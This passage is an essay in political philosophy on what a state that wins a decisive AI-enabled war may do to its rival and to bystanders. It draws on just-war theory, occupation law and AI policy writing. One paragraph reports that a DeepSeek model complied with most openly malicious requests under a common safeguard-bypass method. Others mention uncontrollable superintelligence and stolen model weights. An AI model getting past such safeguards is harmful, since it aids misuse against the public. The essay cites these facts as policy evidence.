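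Requiring B to use A's AI systems would be the most thorough kind of cultural reconstruction. If B's schools and courts had to use A's models, those models would answer children's questions about religion and history, and advise judges on what was fair, with values that people in A had chosen. Bass's argument about culture rules this out. Walzer is more permissive, since he thinks an army that has rightly overthrown a murderous regime may change a country's politics, but he does not extend this to its culture. He defends the sex-equality clause that the Americans put into Japan's constitution partly because the Japanese remain free to repeal it. B would have no such freedom if it could not retrain or replace A's models.

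A could reasonably insist that any model it supplied to B refuse to help design weapons. It would have a much weaker case for offering free medical AI on condition that B's schools adopted its models too. Rawls thinks that even an organisation like the United Nations should not offer its members incentives to become more liberal, because that would cause serious conflict among them. Although he was not writing about a supplier with no competitors, his worry seems to apply more strongly there, since such a supplier's offers would be very hard to refuse.

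### Independence at another state's mercy

Suppose that A does everything this view requires. It withdraws its troops, removes its hidden code, and does not interfere in B's election. A few months later, B's parliament debates a bill to share B's research with C. A has said nothing about the bill, but every member knows that A could black out the country before the vote and that no state could stop or punish it. Some members quietly drop the clauses that A might dislike, so it is hard to say whether B is independent.

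On the republican view of freedom, which goes back to ancient Rome, B's citizens would be less free after the withdrawal than they were before A pulled ahead, even if A never interfered with them again. Republicans in this sense think that being free means not living under someone else's power, whether or not that person uses it. Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, recalls the Roman view that a slave had no freedom, however much latitude the master allowed. The same reasoning can apply to countries. *The Domination of States* (2016) reports Pettit's view that when a state is dominated its citizens are too, so relations between states should also be free of domination.

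The objection also has force by Walzer's own standards. He says that a reconstructed state must literally be able to order its creators to leave. B could give that order, but A would decide whether it had any effect. In *Just and Unjust Wars* he says that a better peace is one in which ordinary people and their self-government are safer than before. If that includes the people of B and C, as it presumably should, a peace that depends on A's goodwill is not obviously better.

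Defenders of withdrawal can reply that the republican standard is too demanding. According to Nathan Wood's *Republican International Relations*, individuals might be free from domination only if all nations were equally powerful or a global sovereign protected weak nations from strong ones. The world has never had either, so if independence required one of them, hardly any small country would ever have been independent, and B would be in the same position as most countries. A global sovereign would also have to be strong enough to restrain A, and since only A could build one, A might well control it.

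Defenders of withdrawal can also say that having power over a state is different from ruling it. Walzer (2018), in the *Dissent* essay *Is There an American Empire?*, considers whether American dominance of the world market amounts to an empire. He observes that empire is a form of political domination, and that it is not clear that dominating a market or extracting profits requires political domination. After the withdrawal, B would make its own laws, raise its own taxes and command its own police. This would be an enormous change for anyone who had lived under A's governor, and a theory should recognise it. Pettit's theory can, because he treats domination as a matter of degree. But Niko Kolodny has challenged the role that republicans give to non-domination when they work out what the law and the state should do, so B could not treat Pettit's standard as settled.

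The republican's best answer is that small countries have usually had some protection that B would lack. They could inflict heavy losses on an invader, find a stronger friend, or count on the conqueror's rivals to exploit its distraction. Wood's condition of equal power is meant to ensure that no nation can impose its will on another "without penalty", and the ordinary world meets that condition partly and unevenly. A decisive advantage would remove the penalty altogether, so the comparison with ordinary small states is weaker than it looks.

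A better defence of withdrawal is that B never had a right to be able to resist A. B had a right to govern itself without foreign rule, and A has restored that. A does not wrong B by being strong, just as B did not wrong its weaker neighbours before the war by being stronger. This seems right about what A has done, but it does not follow that A may hold such power on any terms it likes. Someone who innocently comes to own the only well in a desert still owes his neighbours some assurance about the water. A could give B similar assurance about its power only by binding itself in some way or by giving up part of its lead.

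A's withdrawal would probably restore B's independence in the sense that Walzer, Bass and Rawls meant, but it would not make that independence secure. They wrote about victors who had rivals, limited budgets and tired soldiers, and who would eventually want to go home. This view helps C even less than B, because A never sent troops there and has none to withdraw. Members of C's parliament would have the same reason as members of B's to drop a clause that A might dislike.

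## The view that a winner may govern or remake a dangerous rival for a time

It is right for A to leave B only if decent people will govern it. Suppose B's government started the war and used its AI to track down and murder members of an ethnic minority. If A drives back B's army, collects compensation and goes home, the murderers will still govern the survivors. Walzer, Bass and Orend all think A may do more than this, and Bass thinks it must. A could take temporary authority over B, meaning power that it holds for a stated purpose and must give up once it has achieved that purpose. The three disagree about how bad a regime must be before A may do this.

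### Which regimes a victor may remake

Nazi Germany is the easy case for this view. In a passage of *Just and Unjust Wars* that Bass quotes, Walzer says that the Germans had to live under "political tutelage" until a new, anti-Nazi regime existed. He calls this a consequence of their failure to overthrow Hitler themselves. The tutelage took away their independence for a time but none of their other rights, and it assumed that a German nation would still exist afterwards.

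The appeal to the Germans' failure is the weakest part of this argument, and it would be even weaker in B's case. If B's police can use AI to read every message, anyone who tried to organise a revolt would probably be imprisoned the same day. It seems harsh to deny a citizen a say in her country's affairs because she did not bring down its government.

Bass has a better reason, because it concerns the regime and not its subjects. He argues that a government that has tried to exterminate its own citizens has no claim to recognition as a state, so somebody has a duty to replace it. The victor may impose more stable institutions, put the killers on trial and even intervene in the schools to make the next generation more humane, but it must aim to reform the country, not take revenge on it. Bass rejects the plan of Henry Morgenthau, Roosevelt's treasury secretary, to carve Germany into agrarian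 cantons. The nearest equivalent in B would be to close its chip factories and data centres for good and leave it with a 1980s economy. Bass's reasoning rules that out too, however guilty the regime was.

Walzer holds that only a state that has intervened acquires this duty. He says that when Vietnam invaded Cambodia and overthrew the Khmer Rouge, it became bound to keep saving lives there, while China, which did not intervene, owed the Cambodians nothing. He admits that this is odd, but excuses the bystanders partly because a state cannot be obliged to risk its own citizens' lives for strangers. A might be able to depose a murderous government without risking its citizens' lives, so this excuse would hardly apply to it. That suggests A would have a duty to stop genocide anywhere, including in C. This duty would also give A a standing reason to overthrow governments, which is a good argument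 for defining genocide narrowly and letting someone other than A decide when it is happening.

Imperial Japan is a harder case than Nazi Germany. In 1977 Walzer thought that the right to conquer and rebuild a country had not arisen in the war against Japan. He limited that right to regimes whose crimes threaten the deep values behind independence and territorial integrity, and only where the threat is inherent in the regime. Bass asks why this covers Hitler's Germany and not Hirohito's Japan, which had menaced its neighbours at least since it invaded Manchuria and whose aggression seemed to have deep roots in the imperial state. He adds in a footnote that nothing Japan did was a precise counterpart to the Holocaust, but that most historians would probably say it was murderous enough, in Nanjing and elsewhere, to meet Walzer's own criteria.

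Walzer has since moved partway toward this view. In a later chapter, he calls the constitution that the Americans wrote for Japan "a legitimate imposition", partly because it created a democracy. But he does not revisit in that chapter whether the Allies should have conquered Japan in order to write one.

Suppose that B's regime has attacked two neighbours in ten years but massacred nobody. Bass says he will not settle what a victor may do with an aggressive dictatorship, although his conclusion allows only the political changes necessary to prevent another war. Walzer is ambiguous. In one place he says that the old view needs revising for regimes that are inherently "aggressive and murderous", and in another he lists the duties of those who overthrow an "aggressive or murderous" one. Only the second phrase covers B, which is aggressive but not murderous. Orend allows the most, since he would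 let the victor rehabilitate any aggressor in proportion to how depraved its regime is. A B that attacked its neighbours might get a new general staff and a parliament with real control over the army, while a B that murdered a minority might get a new constitution.

Orend's sliding scale fits the variety of real regimes better than a single line does, but someone has to decide how depraved B is, and after A's victory that would probably be A. Outsiders can usually tell whether a government has committed mass murder, but they would find it much harder to show that A had placed B too high on the scale. Bass's cruder line therefore seems safer when nobody can correct the victor, even though it will sometimes leave a nasty regime in place.

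Bass also worries about how to identify a regime like Hitler's. Walzer had described Nazism as a deliberate challenge to the existence of a world of shared values. Bass points out that this test might cover communists or radical Islamists who want to reorder the whole world, but not Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire or Franjo Tudjman of Croatia, who were vicious but had only local ambitions. The test depends more on what people want than on what they have done. It would be dangerous for A to use, since B's leaders may well have said in speeches that whoever builds superintelligence first will lead the world, and A's own leaders may have said the same.

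### Who should do the governing, and how much of it

One of Bass's three provisos is that the reconstruction need not be neutral between perpetrators and victims. UN peacekeepers tried to be neutral in the 1990s, with disastrous results in Rwanda and Bosnia. A could therefore give B's surviving minority more seats on an interim council than their numbers would warrant, and bar officials who had helped with the killing.

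Bass also wants a wide range of other governments to take part where possible, because a victor will find it harder to make diplomatic or economic gains while they are watching. He takes the presence of Russian soldiers in the NATO-led mission in Bosnia as a powerful sign that the mission was not imperial. Walzer is less confident about joint efforts, because each state tends to think the others should do more and one withdrawal can make the whole effort collapse. He suggests that a single state might do the work better if it accepted international regulation in exchange for material help. But A would need no help, so it would have nothing to gain by accepting the regulation.

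*War's Aftermath and the Ethics of War* reports James Pattison's view that the burdens of rebuilding should fall on whoever can rebuild most effectively, whether or not they fought. After a decisive victory, that would nearly always be A. But Pattison's principle covers only the burdens, so A could do the rebuilding without holding power over C. Its AI could design the hospitals and restore the water supply while judges and administrators from C decided who had committed crimes and when to hold elections. This would satisfy both Pattison and Bass.

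Bass's remaining proviso is that the task is to create a non-genocidal society, not a perfect one. This has been easy to accept because nobody could create a perfect society. Walzer says that the United States had no obligation to build a Swedish-style social democracy in Afghanistan, because it couldn't. A might come much closer to succeeding. Its AI could plan B's schools, run B's welfare system and spot corrupt officials, and A's leaders would ask why they should settle for a decent B when they could have an excellent one. The only remaining restraint would be Walzer's moral limit, that an intervening state may not impose its own version of just politics without regard to the version held by the people it has rescued.

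Whether A should rebuild B also depends on what kind of state A is. Bass says almost any rescuer is acceptable while a genocide is going on, but he would prefer that an illiberal state not rebuild the country afterwards. He thinks Vietnam was entitled to install a non-genocidal government in Cambodia, but he condemns the arbitrary arrests and torture that followed. If A's leaders had used their AI to make themselves dictators at home, they could still rightly stop a genocide in B, but they would be the wrong people to design its constitution.

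### The law of occupation

International lawyers have written stricter rules for this situation than anything in Bass or Orend. Following the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti, the political theorist Jean Cohen (2006), in *The Role of International Law in Post-Conflict Constitution-Making*, defines an occupation as a power's effective control, without the sovereign's consent, of territory to which it has no sovereign title. Under the older right of conquest, a victor could annex what it had taken, set up a client state or give the land to someone else. Nineteenth-century lawyers replaced this right with the idea that an occupier only administers the territory until a peace treaty decides its future.

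The central rule, Article 43 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, requires an occupier to restore order and safety while respecting, "unless absolutely prevented, the laws in force in the country". The law professor Kristen Boon (2009), in *Obligations of the New Occupier*, explains that the occupied state's sovereignty lies dormant during the occupation. The occupier acts as a trustee and leaves fundamental changes to a later government that represents the population.

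The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 added protections for individuals after the atrocities in occupied Europe showed how little the Hague rules protected them. As Cohen describes it, the convention forbids torture, collective punishment, deportation and the settlement of the occupier's own nationals. It requires the occupier to help schools and hospitals keep working. It also forbids the occupier to create unemployment to make people work for it. That rule might apply if A occupied B and automated its offices so that B's people would depend on A for an income.

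Together these treaties express the conservation principle, which prohibits major changes to an occupied territory's legal, political, economic or social institutions. Boon breaks it down into presumptions that an occupation is temporary, is limited in scope and does not transform the society. Under this principle, A could not rewrite B's property law just because A's economists had found a better one.

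The principle conflicts with Bass's view that the victor should remake a genocidal state, because it legally requires the victor to leave the state's institutions alone. Cohen describes two common responses. Some humanitarian lawyers would widen the occupier's power to legislate so that it can protect human rights. Some realists think the principle is obsolete but refuse to legalise transformation because that would help imperialists. Cohen wants to update the rules but keep their purpose, which is to stop anyone acquiring sovereignty through force or the threat of it. She would therefore forbid occupiers to make sweeping changes that pre-empt the people's own decisions about their political, social and economic system. Under that rule, A could presumably suspend the decrees under which B hunted its minority, but it could not choose between a president and a parliament for B.

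Cohen's version also closes a loophole, because it holds that nobody can acquire sovereignty by force. Under a doctrine called *debellatio*, a victor that had completely destroyed the enemy's state acquired its sovereignty, provided that no other power was still fighting on the enemy's behalf. A could dissolve B's ministries and courts within days, and no other power would be able to fight on for B. Under this doctrine, a more crushing victory would therefore give A a stronger legal claim to B.

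But powerful states have not taken the conservation principle very seriously, so A would have plenty of precedents for ignoring it. Boon calls the principle a fiction in practice and notes that the Allies replaced national institutions in Germany and Japan after 1945. She reports that most scholars and states now consider the law of occupation inadequate to modern conditions.

### Control without soldiers

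A might not need to send an army to control B. It could run B's electricity grid through hidden software, or supply chips that stop working when A withdraws a licence. It is unclear whether a court would call this an occupation.

The usual test for occupation suggests that a state controlling a rival through software would not be occupying it. As Boon reports, the International Court of Justice said in 2004 that territory is occupied when it is "actually placed under the authority of the hostile army", and only as far as the army has established its authority and can exercise it. A bloodless takeover by troops would qualify, because the Fourth Geneva Convention applies even if nobody resists. But software is not an army, and it is hard to say which territory it controls.

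The court has since loosened the test somewhat. In a July 2024 advisory opinion on the Palestinian territories, it said that occupation depends on whether the occupier's authority has been established and can be exercised, not on whether its soldiers are always present. It found that Israel still had obligations in Gaza after withdrawing its troops in 2005, because it still controlled the borders and the taxes on imports and exports, among other things. On this reasoning, A would still have duties if it conquered B, withdrew its troops and kept remote control of B's customs system. The opinion is less helpful if A never sent troops, since Israel's had been in Gaza for decades.

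A sensible test of whether A governs B is who makes the decisions that a government normally makes. If A's systems set B's taxes, decide who may cross the border and tell the police whom to arrest, A is governing B, and B's people are as much under foreign control as they would be under a military governor. If B's own government makes all these decisions but worries that A might cut off its chips, A has a frightening degree of power over B but is not governing it. The existing law of occupation may not cover even the first case. If it does not, A would have a strong incentive to rule by software, because it would have an occupier's power without an occupier's duties. A should accept those duties anyway, because they exist to protect a helpless population, whether or not soldiers made it helpless.

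A could also ask B to sign a treaty inviting A's systems into B's ministries. Occupation is by definition without consent, so A's lawyers would argue that the treaty took the arrangement outside the law of occupation. This argument should fail if B signed out of fear of A, because the principle Cohen relies on covers threatened force as well as actual force. She also wants the rules to apply to occupations that happen without a full-scale war, and most of the ways A could win are like that.

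### How four occupations ended

Every occupier says that it will leave. The table shows when four of them gave up their authority, and how.

| Territory | Began | Ended | Who decided | What the occupier kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman Syria | August 1860 | June 1861 | The European powers and the Ottoman government, by convention | No troops |
| West Germany | 1945 | May 1955 | The United States, Britain and France, by treaty with the West German government | Troops, and rights over Berlin and German unification until 1991 |
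| Japan | September 1945 | April 1952 | The United States and its wartime allies, by a peace treaty that the Soviet Union refused to sign | Military bases, and Okinawa until 1972 |
| Iraq | Spring 2003 | June 2004 | The United States, by agreement with an Iraqi council that the occupiers had appointed | Troops |

Syria is the only case in which other governments set the date for withdrawal in advance, and the French had to ask them for three more months. It was also the easiest occupation to end, because the French had come to stop massacres and not to replace the Ottoman Empire.

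West Germany regained its independence in stages. Germans drafted the constitution of 1949, although the Allied military governors had to approve it, and the Allies kept control of matters such as foreign policy and disarmament until 1955. Something similar could work for B, with A returning control of the schools and courts years before the military laboratories.

Japan had to wait for a single treaty to regain its independence. On the day its government signed that treaty, it also signed another that let the Americans keep their bases. Walzer says that a just occupier makes no claim to permanent bases. The Japanese government agreed to the bases, but refusing would have taken courage while the country was still occupied. A would be tempted to do the same by giving B its independence on the day B agreed to keep A's monitoring software.

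Of the three occupation authorities that remade a government, the one in Iraq left soonest, after 14 months. In that time, according to Boon, it issued 12 regulations, 100 orders and 17 explanatory memoranda on subjects ranging from criminal law to tax. The UN Security Council had given it contradictory instructions. Resolution 1483 told the Americans and the British to obey the Hague and Geneva rules but, as Cohen points out, also called on them to help reform the country's institutions. An early end date is therefore not enough by itself, because an occupier can change a great deal in a short time.

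All four occupiers had reasons to leave that A would lack. France faced suspicious rivals. By the early 1950s the United States wanted West Germany and Japan as willing allies against the Soviet Union, and continued occupation would have bred resentment. In Iraq the Americans faced an insurgency, mounting costs and Iraqi demands for elections. A would have no rival to recruit allies against, and its occupation might cost it almost nothing. Germany and Japan are the best evidence that a victor can remake a country and then give it back, but in both cases the victor badly needed the country's help.

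### Rebuilding and leaving soon

Even a well-meaning occupier may have to choose between rebuilding a country and returning it to its people. In *Moral Responsibilities and the Conflicting Demands of Jus Post Bellum*, the political theorist Mark Evans (2009) argues that a victor that has to occupy a defeated enemy cannot avoid moral questions about reconstruction, so a theory of justice after war must cover much more than the terms of peace. But the theory will surely also require that the occupied people govern themselves again as soon as is reasonably possible. If these demands conflict, the theory may no longer be able to guide the occupier, and Evans asks whether adding *jus post bellum* to just war theory is more problematic than its supporters have realised.

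A might be unable to follow both rules in B. It could hold elections in six months, but the party that organised the murders still has the only working network of local offices and would probably win. If A waits five years, new judges and journalists will be ready, but B will have spent those years under foreign rule.

A's AI would ease part of this problem. It could repair the power grid in weeks and sort through the old regime's files in days, so A would have less excuse for a long stay than the Americans had in Iraq. It could not speed up the rest much, because people need time to learn whether they can trust a new court. And if A's systems administered B well, B's own officials might never learn how to do it. After ten years, B's ministries might have nobody who could write a budget, and A could truthfully say that B was not ready to govern itself.

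Evans argues in a note that a state that wrongly started a war should not always leave at once, because starting the war can give it obligations that may forbid a hasty withdrawal. If A struck B's data centres without provocation and B's government collapsed as a result, leaving the next morning would be a second wrong. But A should not gain power over B by having wronged it, so it would be better for C's officials to run the country while A paid.

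### What an AI winner would have to show

The arguments and the four occupations suggest some tests for any authority that A claimed over B.

A must state a purpose that it could actually achieve. A could finish removing and trying the people who ran the killings and setting up courts that protect the minority. If its purpose were to make sure that B never threatens anyone with AI again, no one could ever say that the job was complete. The purpose should also limit what A may change. If A came to stop a genocide, for example, it has no reason to rewrite B's tax code.

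The authority should end on a fixed date unless somebody renews it, as in Syria. The killers could hide and wait for that date, so it should be possible to extend the authority. But A should have to request the extension and explain why it needs one, and someone else should decide whether to grant it, because a date that A could move at will would do little to limit A's power.

The renewal needs an outside reviewer, and a decisive advantage weakens this test most. Bass relied on other governments watching, and Walzer says that having an international organisation monitor the occupier "isn't a bad idea". Such a body could not overrule A, just as inspectors from C could not. But if it refused to renew the mandate, A's own citizens, courts and soldiers would know that the mandate had run out, and some of them might care. If A's government no longer had to listen to its own citizens, this test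 would have hardly any force.

A cannot always ask for consent at the start, because in a country that has just committed genocide, the majority may have approved of it. Walzer treats the local understanding of legitimacy as a critical but not absolute constraint on the occupier, and that seems right for the first months. After that, the constraint should tighten. Bass says that victors must make themselves accountable to the population and seek its consent for what they do on its behalf. An elected assembly in B could vote on each extension, and the minority could block an early end that would endanger it. A would have to keep its AI out of the campaign and let C check that it had.

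These tests would make it much harder for A to stay and still claim that it was only finishing the job, though they would not make A leave.

### Whether a rival AI programme is reason enough

A's leaders might want to govern B for the simpler reason that B is the only other state that could build superintelligence. None of these writers' arguments justifies this. Walzer and Bass require mass murder or something close to it, and even Orend requires aggression. A strong AI programme is a capability, not an act of aggression, and most of what B might do with it is innocent.

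The argument is more serious if B is about to build a superintelligence that it can't control and that could kill everyone on Earth. Human extinction would be worse than any genocide, so a theory that lets A remake a genocidal state might seem to let it remake a reckless one. Bass also lets victors interfere in ways that can reasonably be expected to prevent another unjust war, and preventing extinction ought to count for at least as much.

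This gives A a reason to stop the project. It is much harder to see why A should also run B's courts and elections when shutting down certain data centres and inspecting the others would remove the danger. The case for governing B would be stronger if B's leaders kept rebuilding the project each time the inspectors left, because the danger would then come from the regime itself, much as Walzer said of Nazism. Even then, A would need evidence of what B's leaders had done, not just what they hoped for. It should start with temporary authority over only B's computing industry.

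If a dangerous AI programme were enough by itself to justify taking away a state's independence, C could also lose its own by building a large enough data centre. The principle would also apply to A, whose programme is the most powerful and might be no better controlled than B's.

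## The view that the winner should keep its lead

A could take no more than B owed, leave B's politics alone and bring its soldiers home, and still be far ahead of every other state in AI. Orend, Walzer and Bass limit what A may do to others, but they do not ask a victor to make itself weaker. Some writers on AI think A would be reckless to do so. They believe the world is safer if a reasonably decent state keeps the most powerful systems to itself than if tyrants, terrorists and careless companies have them too. These writers mostly have the United States and China in mind, and they say more about getting ahead than about what to do afterwards, so parts of the case for A keeping its lead are inferences.

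### Aschenbrenner's bargain

The most specific proposal comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness. He wants the United States and its allies to get about two years ahead and then offer China a deal. They would promise non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and China would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence. The deal would also include safety rules, and the allies would make the same offer to their other adversaries. He hopes this will prevent a standoff or a last attempt to sabotage the Western projects.

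If A offered B these terms, B would keep its own parliament, courts and schools, and its hospitals would get A's new medicines. B would have to stop trying to build superintelligence and presumably let inspectors into its large data centres. Many defeated states have had much worse terms. A's promise not to interfere covers most of what Walzer and Bass ask for, although B would have to trust A to keep it.

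A has the most reason to make this offer while B can still do some damage. Once A's advantage is complete, an attack by B would fail, and A could impose the same limits on B's AI without giving anything in return. Aschenbrenner's reasons for the bargain are mainly prudential, so they would not persuade A to offer it at that point.

Aschenbrenner would offer the bargain to adversaries, and C has never been one. But he also wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world, so C would face the restrictions without being offered the bargain. A fair version would have to give C at least as much as it gives B, which was A's enemy.

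Aschenbrenner says that the United States did much the same with nuclear weapons. It offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for a nonproliferation regime, which American military power ultimately underwrote, and he calls this the only path "that's been shown to work". His comparison leaves out another part of the deal. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, commits its members, including the recognised nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The nuclear powers have been slow to do this, and other members often complain. An equivalent clause would require A to negotiate about reducing its lead, which Aschenbrenner does not propose.

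States were also free to stay out of the nuclear treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and all three built nuclear weapons. If C could refuse A's terms, the regime would not cover C. If A sent inspectors to C anyway, C would not have agreed to a bargain.

### Where a lead might go if A gave it up

A could give up its lead by publishing its models, giving copies to B, or shutting its systems down. People who want A to keep its lead can point to a different danger in each option.

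If A published its models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, anyone with enough chips could run them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, points out that users can remove a published model's safeguards. Aschenbrenner worries most about states like North Korea, which American officials say has a national programme for developing biological weapons but only a limited ability to engineer them genetically. He suspects that the programme is limited mainly by the abilities of a small circle of top scientists, a limit that superintelligence would remove.

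James Fearon rejects most of Aschenbrenner's military predictions but agrees with him about this danger. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he guesses that the most worrying effect of advanced AI on security will be to give individuals and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction. He adds that the United States and China might share an interest in preventing this.

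If A gave B copies of its AI systems, the danger would depend on who governed B. Aschenbrenner argues that dictatorships have always ended because dictators depended on people who could turn against them. A dictator with superintelligence could replace the police and the army with robots that never disobey, and use near-perfect lie detection to find anyone disloyal, so his rule might never end. This is a strong reason not to share the systems with the murderous version of B, and it also applies to some states that have never attacked anyone.

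A government that meant no harm might still be careless. According to Anthropic, when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common method of getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures come from an agency of a competing country and a company that competes with DeepSeek, and the models were far weaker than anything A would have. The results still suggest that developers at a similar technical level can differ a lot in how careful they are.

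If A shut its systems down, the lead would pass to whoever was second. Aschenbrenner notes that the arms control treaties of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. If nobody had any, a state that secretly built a few could threaten everyone. Similarly, a small hidden AI project would matter little while A was far ahead, but it might be decisive if A had stopped.

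Aschenbrenner also thinks that a lead gives a state time to work on safety. A state two months ahead of its rival would rush, while a state two years ahead could stop for six months during the most dangerous period to check its systems. After a victory, A could stop for much longer. This is perhaps the best safety argument for keeping the lead, but it assumes that A would use the time to work on safety. A's government might prefer to use it to get even further ahead.

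Another argument for waiting is that A can share next year what it keeps this year, but it can never take back weights it has published. Uncertainty about whether sharing would be wise is therefore a reason to delay it. This supports a delay with regular reviews rather than a permanent monopoly, because a monopoly could also become impossible to undo if A's government turned bad.

The dangers of spreading the systems are not a reason to withhold their benefits. If A's AI designs a malaria vaccine, A can give C the vaccine without giving it the AI. The dangers also do not show that a single state should have the systems. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of misuse as low if the United States runs one national project and takes unilateral control of AI worldwide, partly because fewer people would get dangerous capabilities. But they also rate it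 as low under an internationally agreed halt, and they think the national project carries a high risk of war, of losing control of the AI and of locking the world into harmful values. They admit that a halt would be difficult to arrange. If they are right, the danger of spreading the systems is a reason to have few projects or none, and joint control by several states might also reduce that danger.

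### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei argued that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority" over autocracies and might be able to turn it into a durable advantage. He called the hopeful version of this future an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States as the only superpower.

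By 2026 he was writing more about risks. In January he published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he wants democracies to use AI for defence but never for mass surveillance of their own citizens or propaganda aimed at them. He also wants democracies to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

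This conflicts with Aschenbrenner's bargain, because A cannot promise not to interfere in B's affairs and also use its AI to weaken B's government from within. If B is an autocracy that has attacked nobody, Bass's presumption against changing other states' politics rules out weakening its government this way, and Rawls would also object if B were something like Kazanistan. Even if B had started the war, A would be breaking the terms on which B had stopped fighting.

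Anthropic, Amodei's company, has stated a more modest aim. In a May 2026 paper, it argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they enforced their controls on chip exports and stopped Chinese companies from copying their models. Anthropic says that calling the competition a race wrongly implies that somebody will conclusively win it. In the paper's good scenario, a long lead gives democracies time to set the rules for advanced AI, makes them more attractive partners and gives the United States leverage over Beijing. Yet Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American advantage over Iraq in 1991. If he is right, the lead that Anthropic recommends could end a competition that the company expects to continue.

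Anthropic would gain commercially if governments held back its Chinese competitors. The Decoder reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. This is a reason to check its claims about how far ahead American companies are, though it doesn't show that Anthropic is wrong.

A coalition could restrain its strongest member in a way that no outsider could. If A depended on its allies for chips, they could refuse to supply it. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes that the most advanced AI chips come mainly from American companies working with manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea and with ASML in the Netherlands. But a superintelligence might soon show A how to make the chips itself, and its allies would then have no more leverage over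 A than B does. They would need to secure a say in how A used its systems before A could make its own chips.

### Holding the lead, stopping rivals and ruling them

People who defend A's lead may have any of three policies in mind. A could keep its own systems and leave other states free to build theirs, use its lead to stop them from building, or use its lead to govern them. Aschenbrenner's bargain would stop the rivals by agreement instead of by force. An argument for the first policy is not enough to justify the second.

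The theories of limited war aims leave A free to keep its own systems. Orend's ceiling applies to what a victor takes from others, and A did not take its research from B. Few people would say that the United States had to scrap its air force after driving Iraq out of Kuwait. This freedom does not extend to things A took from B during the war, such as chips worth more than the compensation B owed, or researchers whom A refuses to send home. A might also owe others a share of its lead for reasons unrelated to how wars should end.

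The justification for stopping another state's project depends on which state it is. If B attacked A, the limits on war aims allow A to restrict and inspect the programme that B used, for some years, but they allow no action against C. A regime against the spread of superintelligence would cover every state and have no end date, so no war could justify it, however badly B had behaved.

A would have to argue that C's project was a danger in itself. If C were training a model that could design a lethal virus, on servers that criminals had already broken into twice, that would come close to the immediate danger that Grotius required, but a new data centre in C would fall far short of it.

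Brundage suggests a better way to enforce limits, in which a group of states threatens a country for breaking well-defined standards. He distinguishes this from one state striking a rival because there are no agreed standards. The group could first cut off the supply of chips or remotely disable those it had already sold, then impose tariffs or embargoes. It would make military threats last, and only when a system posed a clear and imminent danger. The standards would have to apply to A as well, or C could reasonably say that A was protecting its monopoly.

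Even a fair regime could grow into something like foreign rule. Training the best models now takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so inspectors could concentrate on a limited number of large sites. But Brundage notes that better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. If a warehouse of ordinary computers were one day enough to build a dangerous system, A could enforce its ban only by searching C's warehouses and watching C's engineers. Inspections that at first covered thirty data centres might expand until A was policing C's universities. The regime's rules should therefore specify what A may inspect, and A should need C's consent to extend them.

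The 1991 Gulf War shows that a state can have an enormous lead and still hold back. Aschenbrenner uses it to illustrate what a technological lead of 20 or 30 years is worth. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and 292 coalition soldiers died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Walzer and Bass admire the same war because the coalition stopped once it had freed Kuwait. The United States still had its lead in 2003, when it occupied Iraq. A government can choose to keep its lead without using it to rule others, but it cannot ensure that later governments will do the same.

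### Whether the lead would last

If A's lead would grow on its own, A could leave other states' projects alone and still stay ahead. If the lead would disappear within a year, A could keep it only by stopping those projects, which limited war aims mostly do not allow. So the evidence on how long leads last also bears on how much force A would need.

The current lead is fairly small. In May 2026, Anthropic said American models were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, but called such estimates uncertain. Chinese companies have often published their models' weights, so the gap between the best models and those that anyone can download was probably not much longer. However, Anthropic says the leading Chinese companies now tend to keep their best models private.

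The lead looks even smaller when compared with the difference in chip production. According to one analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Anthropic says the lead is small despite this because Chinese companies smuggle in American chips, rent them in other countries and train their own models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). If that is right, a state can have far more computing power than its rival and still be only months ahead.

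A state whose models were six months ahead might be years ahead as a military power, or not ahead at all. Fearon points out that a brilliant idea for a drone swarm is useless until somebody has built the factories and an army has learned to use the drones, which takes thousands of decisions by people who disagree with each other. Anthropic thinks that a government could deploy a new capability within weeks, but it also treats a country's adoption of AI as a separate contest, and warns that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that existing measures of its abilities are imprecise.

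Katzke and Futerman (2024) explain in *The Manhattan Trap* that espionage could also shorten a lead. A rival that steals a model's weights gets the result of years of expensive research at very little cost, and no project can protect itself perfectly against bribery, blackmail or ideology. The Soviet Union got key information through leaks from even the Manhattan Project. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a short version of the same argument, notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years.

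Aschenbrenner agrees that an unguarded lead would not last. He wrote in 2024 that China could easily infiltrate American AI companies, and a person could pass on the key ideas in a one-hour call. But he thinks the government could secure the companies if it acted soon. Katzke and Futerman reply that extreme security would be expensive, deter talented researchers and concentrate the work in a few places that an enemy could attack.

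This evidence is about states that are still competing. Espionage could easily stop a state from gaining a decisive advantage, but it is less likely to end one. After its victory, A could have its own AI guard its secrets. Anyone in B who stole them would still need enough chips to run what they had stolen, and if B had started the war, A's inspectors might be watching B's chips.

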